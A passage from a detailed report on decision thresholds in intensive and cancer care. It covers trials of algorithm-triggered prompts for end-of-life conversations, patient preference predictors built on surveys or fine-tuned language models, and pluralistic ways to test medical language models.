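| 0.25 | 20% | Continue |
| 0.54 | 35% | Tie |
| 1 | 50% | Withdraw |
| 4 | 80% | Withdraw |
| 9 | 90% | Withdraw |

People may find a threshold easier to understand as a number of patients. A threshold of 20% means accepting up to four failures for every success. Sinclair, Cook and colleagues use a similar measure, the largest number of patients worth treating to prevent one bad event, and note that it depends on the values of clinicians and patients.

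Estimating *H* takes care because treatment can fail in two ways. Of every 100 patients like this one, 60 would die after more suffering and 5 would survive in a state they find unacceptable. Suppose the patient rates the first outcome at 25 points of harm and the second at 500. The average harm of failure is then about 62 points, and the threshold rises from 20% to 38%, just above the forecast. A few bad survivals can therefore reverse the decision, and a model that predicts only death can't estimate how many there will be.

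The harm of the treatment is also uncertain. If the patient suffers equally whether or not they survive, the threshold is the burden of treatment divided by the value of survival. In the earlier QALY calculation, two weeks of suffering counted for 0.04 and survival for 2.1, so the threshold would be about 2%. If each day of suffering counted 22 times as much, it would be 40%.

Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting an outcome twice. If a model predicts *acceptable* survival, a developer shouldn't also reduce *B* because some survivors will be badly disabled, since the forecast has already excluded them. They also give a version of the rule for preventive drugs that includes the patient's values. A drug is worth taking when the risk of the event without treatment exceeds

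(relative value of harm × risk of harm) ÷ relative risk reduction

As an invented example, suppose a blood thinner causes serious bleeding in 2% of patients and prevents 80% of new clots. Someone who considers a bleed as bad as a clot should take the drug if their risk of a clot is above 2.5%. For someone who considers a bleed three times as bad as a clot, the threshold is 7.5%.

Doctors rarely use such calculations. According to Djulbegovic and colleagues, one reason is that the original model's thresholds seemed implausibly far from the ones doctors apply in practice. They think the gap exists partly because the model left out patients' values, and partly because people don't always choose the option with the best average result.

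### A trial as a test

In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer later added the option of testing before treating, which gives two thresholds. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and test first between the two, where the test is worth its risks.

A time-limited trial is a kind of test. For the patient who considers failure as bad as success is good, suppose that one week would show for certain whether treatment will work. If it was going to fail, the patient would endure one week of it instead of two. If that halves the harm, the threshold falls from 50% to 33%, so at a 35% chance of recovery a trial is slightly better than withdrawing treatment. In practice, a week leaves some doubt, so the threshold for a trial lies between 33% and 50%, depending on how much the week would reveal.

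### Whose threshold the software applies

Many diagnostic systems calculate a probability but show the doctor only a recommendation. The software recommends follow-up when the probability exceeds a cut-off, which a programmer has often chosen. Stanford HAI's *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022) reports the case against this practice made by the ethicist Kathleen Creel and three co-authors: Anya Plutynski, who had already written about trade-offs in cancer screening; Abhinav Jha, who builds AI systems; and the philosopher Jonathan Birch.

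Creel and her co-authors argue that the cut-off should follow the patient's values, and their main example is breast screening. A low cut-off sends more healthy women for biopsies, while a high one misses more cancers. Setting a single cut-off for everyone imposes one judgement of how bad each error is, but patients disagree about that. Some would do almost anything to avoid missing a cancer, while others mainly want to avoid unnecessary surgery.

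Stanford HAI describes three ways to use the probability:

- The software applies a fixed cut-off and tells the doctor only what it recommends.
- The software sets a personal cut-off from the patient's values, without the doctor's judgment.
- The doctor sees the probability and uses it together with the patient's wishes.

Patient focus groups at Stanford and Washington University rejected both the fixed threshold and the one set automatically for each patient because neither involved the doctor, according to Stanford HAI. They preferred that the doctor and patient set the threshold together. The data come from *Survey of patient advocacy groups regarding the use of AI* (Birch, Creel and colleagues, 2021), which surveyed members of groups linked to those two universities and Johns Hopkins. Most respondents accepted AI only alongside a human reader, and most worried that a person or a program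 would hide uncertainty from them or ignore their values.

These answers aren't a rejection of personalised software. Creel and her co-authors also support a design in which the software tailors its recommendation to the patient and a clinician can overrule it. However, members of advocacy groups are probably more engaged than most patients, and the survey asked about cancer screening, so families of patients on ventilators might answer differently.

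Creel and her co-authors propose finding out what patients value through a short questionnaire before the scan, modelled on those financial advisers use to measure investors' tolerance for risk. It would cover false alarms, missed diagnoses, overtreatment and quality of life. For example, patients might rate how strongly they agree that they would rather risk complications from surgery on a harmless tumour than miss a cancer. They could also depart from their usual preference on a particular occasion.

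Such answers don't yet give a threshold. Two people who strongly agree with the statement about surgery might have thresholds of 2% and 20%, so a developer who turns agreement into a percentage is making the value judgment that the questionnaire was meant to leave to patients. Stanford HAI suggests a cut-off of 90% or more for a patient who wants to avoid treatment. Under the formula, this means a false alarm is at least nine times as bad as finding a cancer is good, and few people who dread surgery would agree. The figure is presumably an illustration, but it shows why developers should calculate cut-offs from *H* and *B*. In intensive care, a better question might be how many patients should go through two more weeks of treatment for one of them to get home.

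### Time, unstable answers and liability

Asking patients takes time. *‘It’s given us the opportunity’*, a study of a UK programme for conversations about serious illness, describes 30-minute double outpatient appointments. A screening service couldn't give every patient that long, so the proposed questionnaire is short. In intensive care, the team should be meeting the family anyway, and it doesn't need an exact threshold. If the chance of success is 35%, the team only needs to know whether the patient would consider failure more than about half as bad as success is good.

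Answers can also change with the wording of the question, as the experiments on lung cancer treatment showed. This matters only if the threshold moves from one side of the forecast to the other. If a patient's answers put the threshold between 10% and 25%, a 35% chance supports continuing whichever answer is used. If they range from 25% to 45%, the calculation doesn't settle the choice, and the team should say so. The forecast may need a range too, especially if the model learned from few patients or from patients unlike this one. Other patients have no clear preference, so the software still needs a default threshold. Someone has to choose it, but doctors can see and change it if the developer makes it visible.

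Doctors may also worry about liability. If a doctor doesn't order a biopsy because the patient dreads unnecessary ones, and the patient turns out to have cancer, a personal cut-off might be harder to defend in court than a standard one. A written record of the patient's answers should help, as it does when a patient refuses an operation, though the law will differ between countries.

Patient-specific thresholds give patients more power to refuse treatment than to obtain it. Setting a high threshold amounts to refusing treatment, which patients in most Western countries may do, while setting a low one amounts to requesting treatment that doctors may consider inappropriate. If the constructed patient's surrogate would continue at a 2% chance, putting that threshold into a formula won't oblige the doctors to continue. But if the hospital stops treatment for everyone below a fixed cut-off, self-fulfilling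 predictions will make it hard to discover that the cut-off was too high.

### Predictions that prompt a conversation

Thresholds can follow patients' values only if someone asks patients about them. Some hospitals use a predicted risk of death to decide which patients to have this conversation with. A low threshold makes sense here because a conversation burdens a patient far less than a biopsy or two weeks on a ventilator. A 10% threshold implies that the harm of an unnecessary conversation is one-ninth the benefit of a needed one.

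Cut-offs vary widely. *Characterizing the Documentation of Time-Limited Trials in Goals of Care Notes* describes a 21-hospital health system that used a model to identify patients with more than a 30% risk of dying within 90 days. A planned trial of palliative care at 48 US hospitals requires at least a 70% risk of dying within a year, according to the registry entry reproduced by Syfrah. For the formula to give 70%, an unneeded consultation would have to do more than twice as much harm as a needed one does good. That is implausible, so the cut-off probably reflects a shortage of specialists or the needs of the research.

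The best-known trial, reported in *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (Manz, Parikh and colleagues, 2020), took place at nine University of Pennsylvania cancer clinics. An algorithm used health records to estimate each patient's risk of dying within 180 days. Clinicians received a weekly email comparing how many serious illness conversations they and their colleagues had held. These are structured discussions of what patients understand about their illness and what matters to them. The email linked to a list of up to six patients with the highest risk, all at 10% or more. Clinicians who had not opted out also got a text reminder on the morning of each listed patient's appointment.

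The clinics started the programme in stages, in random order, and those still waiting served as the comparison group. The first analysis covered 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients. Clinicians documented a conversation after 3.6% of visits with high-risk patients before the programme and 15.2% during it.

*Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports results after 40 weeks, when the trial included 20,506 patients. The conversation rate for high-risk patients was 3.4% without the programme and 13.5% with it. Among patients who died, 10.4% received chemotherapy or immunotherapy in their last 14 days without the programme, compared with 7.5% with it. Admissions to intensive care in the last month of life, enrolment in hospice and deaths in hospital didn't change significantly.

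The result for late treatment is weaker than it first appears. Among the high-risk patients, whom the reminders targeted, late treatment fell only from 8.3% to 7.2%, which wasn't statistically significant. Among all patients who died, the odds ratio was about 0.70 in the raw figures but 0.25 after adjusting for clinic and period, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the statistical model. Only 24 patients in the comparison group had received late treatment. The algorithm also missed many of the patients it was meant to find, since 44% of those who died weren't in the high-risk group.

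### Whether the forecast makes the difference

The Pennsylvania programme combined forecasts with reminders and comparisons between colleagues, so the trial can't show how much the forecasts contributed. Two later studies suggest that a forecast alone has little effect. In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025), 51 cancer doctors estimated the life expectancy of three imaginary patients before and after seeing an algorithm's forecast. The share of accurate estimates rose from 55% to about 76%, which is unsurprising because the researchers had centred the numerical forecasts on the answers they counted as correct. But the doctors' recommendations about care planning and palliative care hardly changed.

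Osmanodja, Spencker and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction*, randomly assigned 76 people in Berlin with failing kidney transplants to usual care, with or without a model that predicted the loss of the transplant within a year. The model ranked patients well, with an area under the curve of 0.92. But similar shares of patients in the two groups recalled discussing what they would do if the transplant failed (39% with the model and 40% without). All but one of the doctors who answered a survey had used the tool in at most 30% of visits. They mentioned lack of time, no alerts and no immediate consequence for treatment. The trial could have missed a moderate effect because it was small and the comparison group had far more conversations than expected.

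More prompting doesn't necessarily achieve much more. *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer* (Takvorian, Gabriel and colleagues, 2024) studied 4,450 patients with at least a 10% risk of dying within 180 days. All their clinicians received text message reminders. The trial randomly added a comparison with colleagues for the clinician, a short questionnaire for the patient, both or neither. Within six months, 11.2% of patients had a documented conversation with reminders alone, 11.5% with either addition alone and 14.1% with both. Rates of aggressive care near death didn't differ significantly between the groups.

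*Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger effect from making referral the default. The trial randomly assigned 15 community clinics in Tennessee, with 562 eligible patients, to usual care or automatic referral. The algorithm scored patients' need for palliative care from guideline criteria and didn't predict death. Unless the doctor objected within 48 hours, a nurse phoned the patient and offered a consultation. About 44% of patients at the automatic-referral clinics had a consultation, compared with 8% at the usual-care clinics. Among patients who died, 6.5% received cancer drugs in their last 14 days, compared with 16.1% under usual care, but these percentages represent only 6 and 14 people.

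The results in hospital wards are less encouraging. An Australian trial, *Impact of a prospective feedback loop aimed at reducing non-beneficial treatments*, covered 4,268 older patients who might be near the end of life. Hospital teams first worked as usual and later received notifications about such patients, but these did not reduce admissions to intensive care. *Nudging Clinicians to Promote Serious Illness Communication for Critically Ill Patients*, which is closer to the constructed case, found no change in length of stay or hospital deaths. A prompt about treatment alternatives led to earlier orders for comfort care, after 3.6 days instead of 4.5, and 10.9% of patients went to hospice instead of 7.3%. The trial found no effect on 20 other secondary outcomes, so these two findings could partly reflect chance.

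### Did patients get the care they wanted?

Researchers often treat more conversations and less late chemotherapy as improvements. *Exploring the application of Artificial Intelligence in palliative care*, a 2026 review, includes a rise in documented conversations and a fall in late cancer treatment among "clinically meaningful outcomes". *Enhancing goals of care discussions* (Poco, Shah and Malhotra, 2026) pools trials of prompts to clinicians, with documentation as the main outcome and the quality of communication as a secondary one. A note in the record shows that a clinician filled in a template, but not whether the patient understood the prognosis, said what they wanted or later received it.

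A fall in chemotherapy use can also mean that care matches patients' wishes better or worse. Suppose that 10 of every 100 dying patients receive chemotherapy in their last two weeks, and a programme reduces this to 7. Care matches patients' wishes better if the other three didn't want chemotherapy, but worse if they did and their doctors talked them out of it. The measured rate is 7% in both cases. Many patients do want intensive treatment. In Takvorian and colleagues' trial, 62% of the 1,166 patients who answered the questionnaire said they would go through "everything" for a chance to live longer.

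These measures also include only patients who died, whereas a doctor has to decide without knowing who will die. If 100 patients each have a 35% chance of acceptable survival and a threshold of 20%, continuing treatment is right for all of them by their own values, but most will still die after intensive treatment. An audit that counts only the dead would classify those cases as overly aggressive care.

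A high risk of death does not always call for less treatment. In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, software warned doctors when a heart tracing suggested a high risk of death, and those patients received more intensive care. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports that, among 15,965 patients, 3.6% of the alert group died within 90 days, compared with 4.3% of the other group. Doctors can reasonably respond to similar forecasts by trying to rescue one patient and discussing comfort with another, depending on whether the danger is treatable and what the patient wants.

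Patients' own reports come closer to answering the question, but few trials collect them. Manz and colleagues did not measure quality of life or distress. The Tennessee trial measured quality of life and whether patients felt heard and understood, and neither improved significantly. Only 78 patients completed a follow-up questionnaire at 24 weeks, though, so the trial may have missed a benefit. The trial also provides a little evidence about choice. When the nurse offered palliative care to patients whose doctors hadn't objected, 63% accepted, so more than a third did not go along with the default.

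A more convincing trial would record, when the prompt appears, what treatment each patient would accept, update the answer as the illness progresses, and compare the latest answer with the treatment given. It would have to count both unwanted treatment and wanted treatment that the patient didn't receive. If it counted only unwanted treatment, a programme could score well by discouraging everyone from having treatment.

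For the constructed patient, the best time for such a prompt was before admission. If the risk of death is constant, a life expectancy of one to five years implies a roughly 10% to 40% chance of dying within six months, so a model with the Pennsylvania cut-off would probably have flagged them. The patient could then have told a doctor how much treatment they would accept for a few more years. They are now on a ventilator and can't take part in that discussion, so the team has to find out what they would want in another way.

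## Estimating what a patient would want when the patient cannot say

The constructed patient can't tell anyone how they feel about a life of needing help, so the team will ask the surrogate. According to Prince and colleagues, surrogates misjudge patients' preferences in a third to a half of cases, and about 30% of patients change their own preferences over time. Partly because of these errors, researchers have proposed patient preference predictors, programs that estimate which treatment an incapacitated patient would have chosen. Changing preferences are a problem for these programs too, because they can learn only from what people wanted earlier.

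### How often surrogates are wrong

Surrogates wrongly predict what patients would want about a third of the time, according to *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a systematic review by David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler. The review covered 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Patients said whether they would want treatments such as ventilation in hypothetical situations, and surrogates separately guessed their answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* adds that they were right 79% of the time about the patient's current health but only 58% about dementia, so the average understates how often surrogates are wrong in harder situations.

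Surrogates whom patients had chosen predicted the patients' wishes no better than next of kin did, and discussing treatment beforehand didn't improve predictions either. *I Wish I Knew* notes that such discussions seem only to make surrogates less likely to say they don't know.

Prince and colleagues also call surrogates no more reliable than chance. This is too harsh if chance means tossing a coin. But when most patients want the same thing, a better baseline is to always guess the most common answer, and any preference predictor has to beat that too. In one scenario from a study of imagined strokes, also called *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 195 of 200 patients wanted a clot-dissolving drug rather than no treatment. Surrogates predicted 96% of the answers correctly, but always guessing "yes" would have scored 97.5%. The surrogates identified one of the five patients who would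 have refused.

### How often patients change their minds

Prince and colleagues take the 30% figure from *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences*, a 2014 review by Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues. Newer evidence suggests that the share depends heavily on how often researchers ask. Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025) reviewed 25 studies in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*. In ten of them, at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences. Among the better studies, the share of patients who changed was about 7 percentage points higher for each additional assessment. The review counted patients as unstable if they changed at least once, even if they later returned to their original answer.

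In *The Stability of Treatment Preferences Among Patients With Advanced Cancer*, 19% of 104 patients had changed their preference between life-prolonging care and comfort care after one month. A program that reproduced every patient's first answer perfectly would therefore have been right about only 81% of them a month later.

Some preferences are more stable than others. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people and found that 86% gave a stable answer about the importance of being comfortable, but only 61% did about the importance of extending life. The constructed patient's team most needs to know the patient's view on extending life, which is the less stable preference. The reason for a change also matters. Some studies that Murali and colleagues reviewed linked changes to depression, and others linked them to a poor understanding of the prognosis.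 A new answer from someone who now understands their prognosis deserves more weight than the old one, but this is less clear if they gave the new answer during a depression that may lift.

### Predicting from similar people

In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler outlined a predictor based on population-wide data. Annette Rid and Wendler formally proposed it in 2014. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, researchers would survey a large sample of people about their background, health, values and experiences, and ask which treatments they would want in various situations. They would then fit a statistical model to find which characteristics go with which choices. When a patient lost capacity, a doctor would enter the patient's characteristics and condition, and the program would return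 the probability that the patient would want a given treatment.

Shalowitz and colleagues imagine a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD and severe Alzheimer's disease who develops pneumonia. In their view, if 90% of highly educated Native American men over 50 would refuse antibiotics in that condition, that would be strong evidence that he would refuse too.

They had no such survey, so they tested one rule for everybody. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate. The rule used no information about the individual, yet it matched patients' answers in 78.5% of cases, about the same as the 78.4% for surrogates, who knew the patient and were given the same scenarios. These scenarios were probably easier than average, because many involved familiar situations such as a coma.

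The rule predicts that the constructed patient, who would probably still be able to reason and communicate, would want treatment to continue. But it ignores dependence on others, which many older people rate as worse than death. A full predictor would need survey questions about that kind of disability.

### Predicting from the patient's own words

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, proposed a predictor that learns mainly from the individual. They call it the P4. It would work roughly as follows:

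1. The patient agrees in advance to the use of certain data. If the patient has already lost capacity, the surrogate may be able to agree instead.
2. The developer collects what the patient has written or chosen. This might include emails, social media posts, past treatment decisions and recorded conversations with doctors. Better still would be answers to questions about treatment, or choices in a discrete choice experiment. Relatives can fill gaps by answering questions about the patient.
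3. The developer fine-tunes a language model, which means training an existing model further on this material. The model can go through medical questionnaires more often than shopping records, so that they influence it more.
4. The surrogate or doctor describes the situation and asks what the patient would want. The model also estimates how certain the patient would be, how strongly they would feel and how much say they would want their family to have.

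The developer could start from a model that had already learned from population surveys, which would combine the two designs.

The personalised version should help most with people who differ from others of their age and background. Earp and colleagues describe S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted. A population model might predict that most young women like her would refuse tube feeding, while her own writing might suggest that she would want it. In 2024, the evidence that this could work was indirect. Language models had predicted people's film ratings and survey answers, and Earp and colleagues admit that life-or-death decisions are very different from rating films.

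### What the tests show

Nobody can check a prediction against what an unconscious patient wants. Researchers can ask patients who recover, but Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, point out that illness may have changed these patients' views. Researchers therefore mostly test predictors the way they test surrogates, by comparing their predictions with competent people's own answers to hypothetical questions.

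A project using patient data from Harborview plans to ask survivors whether the model's choice was right, according to the article *Should an AI copy of you help decide*. This leaves out everyone who died after doctors withdrew treatment, so the test could easily miss mistakes about patients who would have refused treatment, or who would have wanted it and didn't get it. The project aims for the model to be right about two thirds of the time, which is about as often as surrogates are now.

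The largest published test of a trained predictor is a Swiss study, *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). Starke, Schopp and colleagues used survey data from 1,811 older people to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. They trained one model on demographic data, one on information likely to be in health records, and one that added personal preferences. All three predicted better than the participants' partners, and the best was right 70.6% of the time. That is a large improvement over giving the same answer for everyone if 50% of participants wanted resuscitation, but a very small one if 68% did, because always predicting "yes" would then be right 68% of the time.

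Survey answers may also rest on mistaken beliefs. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* (Meier, Vilpert and colleagues, 2023) found that older Swiss people who overestimated the chance of surviving resuscitation were more likely to want it. A model trained on such answers could accurately predict that a patient would say yes to resuscitation, but this would lead to the wrong treatment if the patient would refuse it knowing the real odds.

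Language models have reached similar accuracy in artificial tests. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-4 examples of a patient's choices between two treatments, and it predicted other choices correctly about 70% of the time. In an experiment that varied the number of examples, accuracy rose from 53% with five to 64% with ten and then levelled off. A summary of the project, *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, describes the data as 50 synthetic patients derived from real choices about cancer care. The team's follow-up, *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?*, notes that models may be predicting the average patient and that it is unclear whether they can capture individual differences.

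There is reason to doubt that a language model can predict a patient's choices just from examples in its instructions. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave language models 20 of a person's own decisions about who should receive a kidney, but this hardly improved predictions of that person's other decisions. A small neural network trained on the same 20 decisions was right 82% of the time in one version of the task and 76% in another, so the examples contained enough information, but the language models failed to use it. Fine-tuning, which Earp and colleagues propose, might work better than adding examples to the instructions.

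Earp and colleagues are also encouraged by a study that interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and built a simulation of each person. The simulations matched people's survey answers about 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. Earp and colleagues suggest that 85% accuracy on medical questions would be much better than most surrogates achieve, but the study's 85% is relative to people's own consistency, not the share of answers predicted correctly. If people repeated their own medical choices 81% of the time, as the cancer patients did after a month, a simulation that did 85% as well would be right about 69% of the time, close to the surrogates' average of 68%.

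Earp and colleagues had not yet completed and formally tested their own P4 when they wrote in 2026. Suppose a first test covered 12 pairs of patients and surrogates, and the program correctly predicted 80% of the patients' answers to medical dilemmas. If each dilemma had two options, random guessing would score 50%, and always choosing the more popular option would score higher. Surrogates have averaged from 58% to 79% depending on the situation, so 80% could be a large improvement or a negligible one. To find out which, researchers would need to compare the program with surrogates who answered the same dilemmas.

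Even then, twelve pairs can't establish much. If the program and the surrogate were equally good, one would still beat the other in at least nine of the pairs about 15% of the time. Asking each patient more questions would make the results for those 12 people more precise, but it wouldn't show how the program performs for patients of other ages, faiths or illnesses.

### Whether a correct guess respects the patient

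Critics of population-based prediction argue that it fails to respect patients even when accurate. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, a 2026 critique, argues that a medical decision should follow the patient's own values and not correlations with race, age or social class. If a woman wants treatment because of her faith, a program using only her postcode might select the right treatment, but the decision would not be based on her faith.

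Learning from the patient's own words addresses some of these objections. Other critics say that a machine still can't appreciate her reasons. Earp and colleagues reply that we don't require relatives to appreciate them either. If a son remembers his father saying he would never want dialysis, doctors take the statement seriously even if the son doesn't know why he said it.

That reply is convincing about reasons, but the father did say something about dialysis. When a model infers a refusal from emails about gardening and politics, there is no such statement. In a better example from Earp and colleagues, the model cites a 1990 email in which a man wrote that he would never want to live unable to communicate. Relatives can discuss what he meant, but they should first check that the email exists, because language models sometimes invent evidence. If they find it, the email probably matters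 more than the model's prediction.

Rebecca Brendel, the Harvard bioethicist, is hopeful about using AI for prognosis but less so about using language models to work out what a patient would have wanted. In the Harvard Gazette's *It's inoperable cancer. Should AI make call about what happens next?*, she says this task is about respect, which means making our best guesses while recognising how complicated people are. She also warns against moving from "is" to "ought". Her example is a survival forecast, but the warning applies equally to a forecast of preferences. Her doubts are a stronger argument against letting a program replace the people who try to understand the patient than against giving those people more evidence.

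People also disagree about what the program should predict. Some patients would refuse an intravenous drug only because they are terrified of needles. Earp and colleagues say that a predictor should follow such a patient's deeper values rather than the refusal. This makes sense for a fear of needles but is hard to apply to the constructed patient. If the patient dreaded depending on others, someone would have to decide whether that was a fear to set aside or a value to respect. Accuracy tests can't settle this, because they score a program on how well it predicts what people say they would choose, including choices made out of fear.

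A simpler way to let people decide for themselves is to show them the prediction while they are still well. Ballantyne and Style, whom Earp and colleagues cite, suggest that a P4 could draft an advance directive for the person to correct and approve. This also partly answers the objection that people might as well write a directive themselves. Earp and colleagues point out that too few people do so, despite decades of campaigns. But the people least likely to complete a directive may also be the least likely to answer a long questionnaire for a predictor, so the predictor would have the weakest data on many of those who need it most.

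### Adapting to disability

Predictors learn what people think of a disability before they have it. Brendel's remarks about quadriplegia suggest that some of these people would later have found life with the disability good. Prince and colleagues therefore want decisions to combine predicted preferences with an independent judgment of the patient's interests, especially when the prediction favours stopping treatment.

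Earp and colleagues answer that surrogates and advance directives have the same weakness. They are right, but software could make that weakness worse by presenting an uninformed opinion as a measured probability, which people may trust more.

People still disagree about whose view should count. Some give priority to the person before the illness, who had a settled view of what made their life worth living, while others give more weight to the survivor, who would have to live with the result. Torke, Alexander and Lantos (2008), in *Substituted Judgment*, go further and argue that the evidence undermines the moral basis for trying to decide as the patient would have. If they are right, predicting the patient's choice is the wrong goal even if the prediction is accurate.

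Adaptation is a weaker reason to continue treatment for the constructed patient than for a young person with a spinal injury. This patient had only one to five years to live before the illness, so a year of adjustment could take up much of the time gained.

### Data that misrepresent the person

Several critics quoted by Earp and colleagues point out that people's social media posts show the version of their lives they want others to see. A patient who posted cheerfully about fighting cancer may have told a sister about being exhausted. Earp and colleagues reply that people also try to look good when they fill in advance directives, and that patients should be able to exclude any source they don't trust. They add that developers could use interviews, questionnaires and health records alongside or instead of social media.

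A model can misrepresent a patient even if its data about them are accurate. If it has little of that data, it may reproduce opinions that were common in its original training data, and the surrogate would then receive other people's views written in the patient's style. Small changes in how the surrogate words the question can also change the answer. Earp and colleagues think that better training and testing could fix both problems, but they acknowledge that language models can sound confident even when their evidence is weak. They want a P4 to report its uncertainty and to be able to answer "I don't know."

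### What happens to the family

Relatives might find it hard to disagree with a program's numerical estimate. If the program gives a 70% chance that a patient would refuse treatment, a daughter who thinks her mother would accept it may feel she has to prove the estimate wrong. Earp and colleagues reply that families already have to give reasons when they disagree with doctors, and that they could decline to use the program. A mismatch between the estimate and a relative's view might even help the relative notice that they were following their own wishes rather than the patient's.

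Many patients seem to care more about accuracy than about who decides. Earp and colleagues cite research in which only 21.8% of respondents still gave priority to family involvement after learning how often surrogates don't know the patient's preferences. By contrast, a major theme in *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* was that surrogates should determine how decisions are made, although 21 of the 26 experienced surrogates supported using predictors. The other five wouldn't use one because they had decided according to the patient's best interests. Some surrogates worried that hospitals would use predictors to deny expensive care, or that predictors would be biased against minority groups.

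The worry about cost is reasonable, because a hospital that wants to free a bed has an incentive to believe a prediction that the patient would refuse treatment. One safeguard would be to give both the surrogate and the doctors the prediction and the data behind it.

### A prediction of 70% for the constructed patient

Suppose a program gives a 70% probability that the hypothetical patient would accept life with the expected disability. If the program is well calibrated, about 70 of every 100 patients with this prediction would accept such a life. This differs from an overall accuracy of 70%, which is little help in judging how sure the program should be in one case.

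The team could combine the prediction with the surrogate's opinion. If the surrogate is right 68% of the time about both kinds of patient, and makes mistakes independently of the program, the probabilities change as follows:

| The surrogate thinks the patient would | Probability that the patient would accept the disability |
|---|---|
| Accept it | 83% |
| Not accept it | 52% |

In the lower row, the two sources nearly cancel out, leaving the team with roughly the estimate it started with. If the program learned partly from the surrogate's answers, the two sources aren't independent, and their agreement would justify less than 83% confidence.

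The prediction also leaves out how strongly the patient would feel. In the earlier QALY calculation, after subtracting 0.04 for two weeks of suffering, continuing treatment was worth about 0.80 to a patient who rated life with the disability at 0.7 and −0.28 to one who rated it at −0.2. With a 70% chance of the first rating and a 30% chance of the second, continuing is worth about 0.48 on average, and withdrawing is worth roughly zero. But if the 30% stands for a patient who would find the disability horrific and rate it at −2, the average falls to about −0.17 and withdrawing is the better choice, even though a predictor that reports only the chance of acceptance would give 70% in both cases.

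The prediction should make the team less willing to withdraw the ventilator now on the assumption that the patient would hate being dependent. The team can also ask which records or statements the prediction came from, whether these concerned a similar disability, and whether anyone remembers the patient saying the opposite. A clear and recent statement by the patient should override the prediction.

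A prediction of what the patient would want shouldn't change the estimated 40% chance of survival or how the doctors treat the patient's pain, and it doesn't count as the patient's consent. *Patient preference predictors revisited* criticises existing models for ignoring the setting, the timing and the patient's relationships. Even if a model correctly predicts that the patient would accept living with the disability, the patient might not accept two more weeks of severe suffering for a 40% chance of surviving with it.

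If the program instead gave a 70% probability that the patient would *not* accept the disability, withdrawing treatment on that basis alone would carry a 30% risk of ending the life of someone who would have accepted it. Continuing treatment indefinitely would carry a greater risk of forcing an unwanted life on the patient. In both cases, a one-week trial is still easier to defend than an immediate decision, provided the team can control the suffering. If the patient wakes up enough to communicate during that week, the team should find out whether the patient can take part in the decision and, if so, use their answer instead of the prediction.

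## Testing a language model when more than one answer is defensible

Researchers can check a preference predictor against what people say they want. A language model that recommends what to do next is harder to test, because when doctors disagree, there is no agreed answer to compare it with. Most medical benchmarks are questions with an answer key. A key still works for some errors, such as recommending a drug the patient is allergic to, which is wrong whatever anyone's values. But suppose doctors split 60 to 40 over a dilemma, and the key records the majority's choice. Doctors then average 60% on that question, and a model that always picks the majority's choice scores 100%. The model looks better than the doctors who supplied the key, although its advice wouldn't suit patients who share the minority's values.

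### Three forms of pluralism

Researchers who accept that several answers can be reasonable call their approach pluralistic. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) defines three ways in which a model can be pluralistic:

- **Overton pluralism.** The model presents every reasonable answer. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that a society treats as acceptable. For the constructed patient, the model would make the case for continuing, for a one-week trial and for withdrawing the ventilator.
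- **Steerable pluralism.** The model faithfully adopts a perspective when told to. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) includes adapting to one user's values under this heading.
- **Distributional pluralism.** The model's answers, over many repetitions, match the spread of opinion in a chosen population. If 24% of doctors would withdraw treatment, the model recommends withdrawal 24% of the time.

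Each form of pluralism needs its own test, and each test has a weakness. To score Overton pluralism, someone must first decide which answers are reasonable, which the *Roadmap* acknowledges may be difficult. A steerable model can give the right answer for the wrong reason. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), a study of decisions in organisations, found that in one field, models were about equally accurate in their final decisions even though they differed greatly in how well they followed an organisation's reasoning. The result of a distributional test depends on which population the tester picks.

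More elaborate methods don't necessarily work better than ordinary prompting. *VITAL* (2025), a health benchmark that covers all three forms, compared prompting with a method that combines a main model with several smaller ones trained on the views of different communities. Prompting consistently covered more of the relevant values. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to offer several perspectives.

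### Building the 50 dilemmas

The most detailed medical test of this kind is VALUEPRISM (unrelated to an earlier dataset called ValuePrism). Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) use it in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* to infer values from decisions, because both doctors and language models often choose in ways that don't match the values they state.

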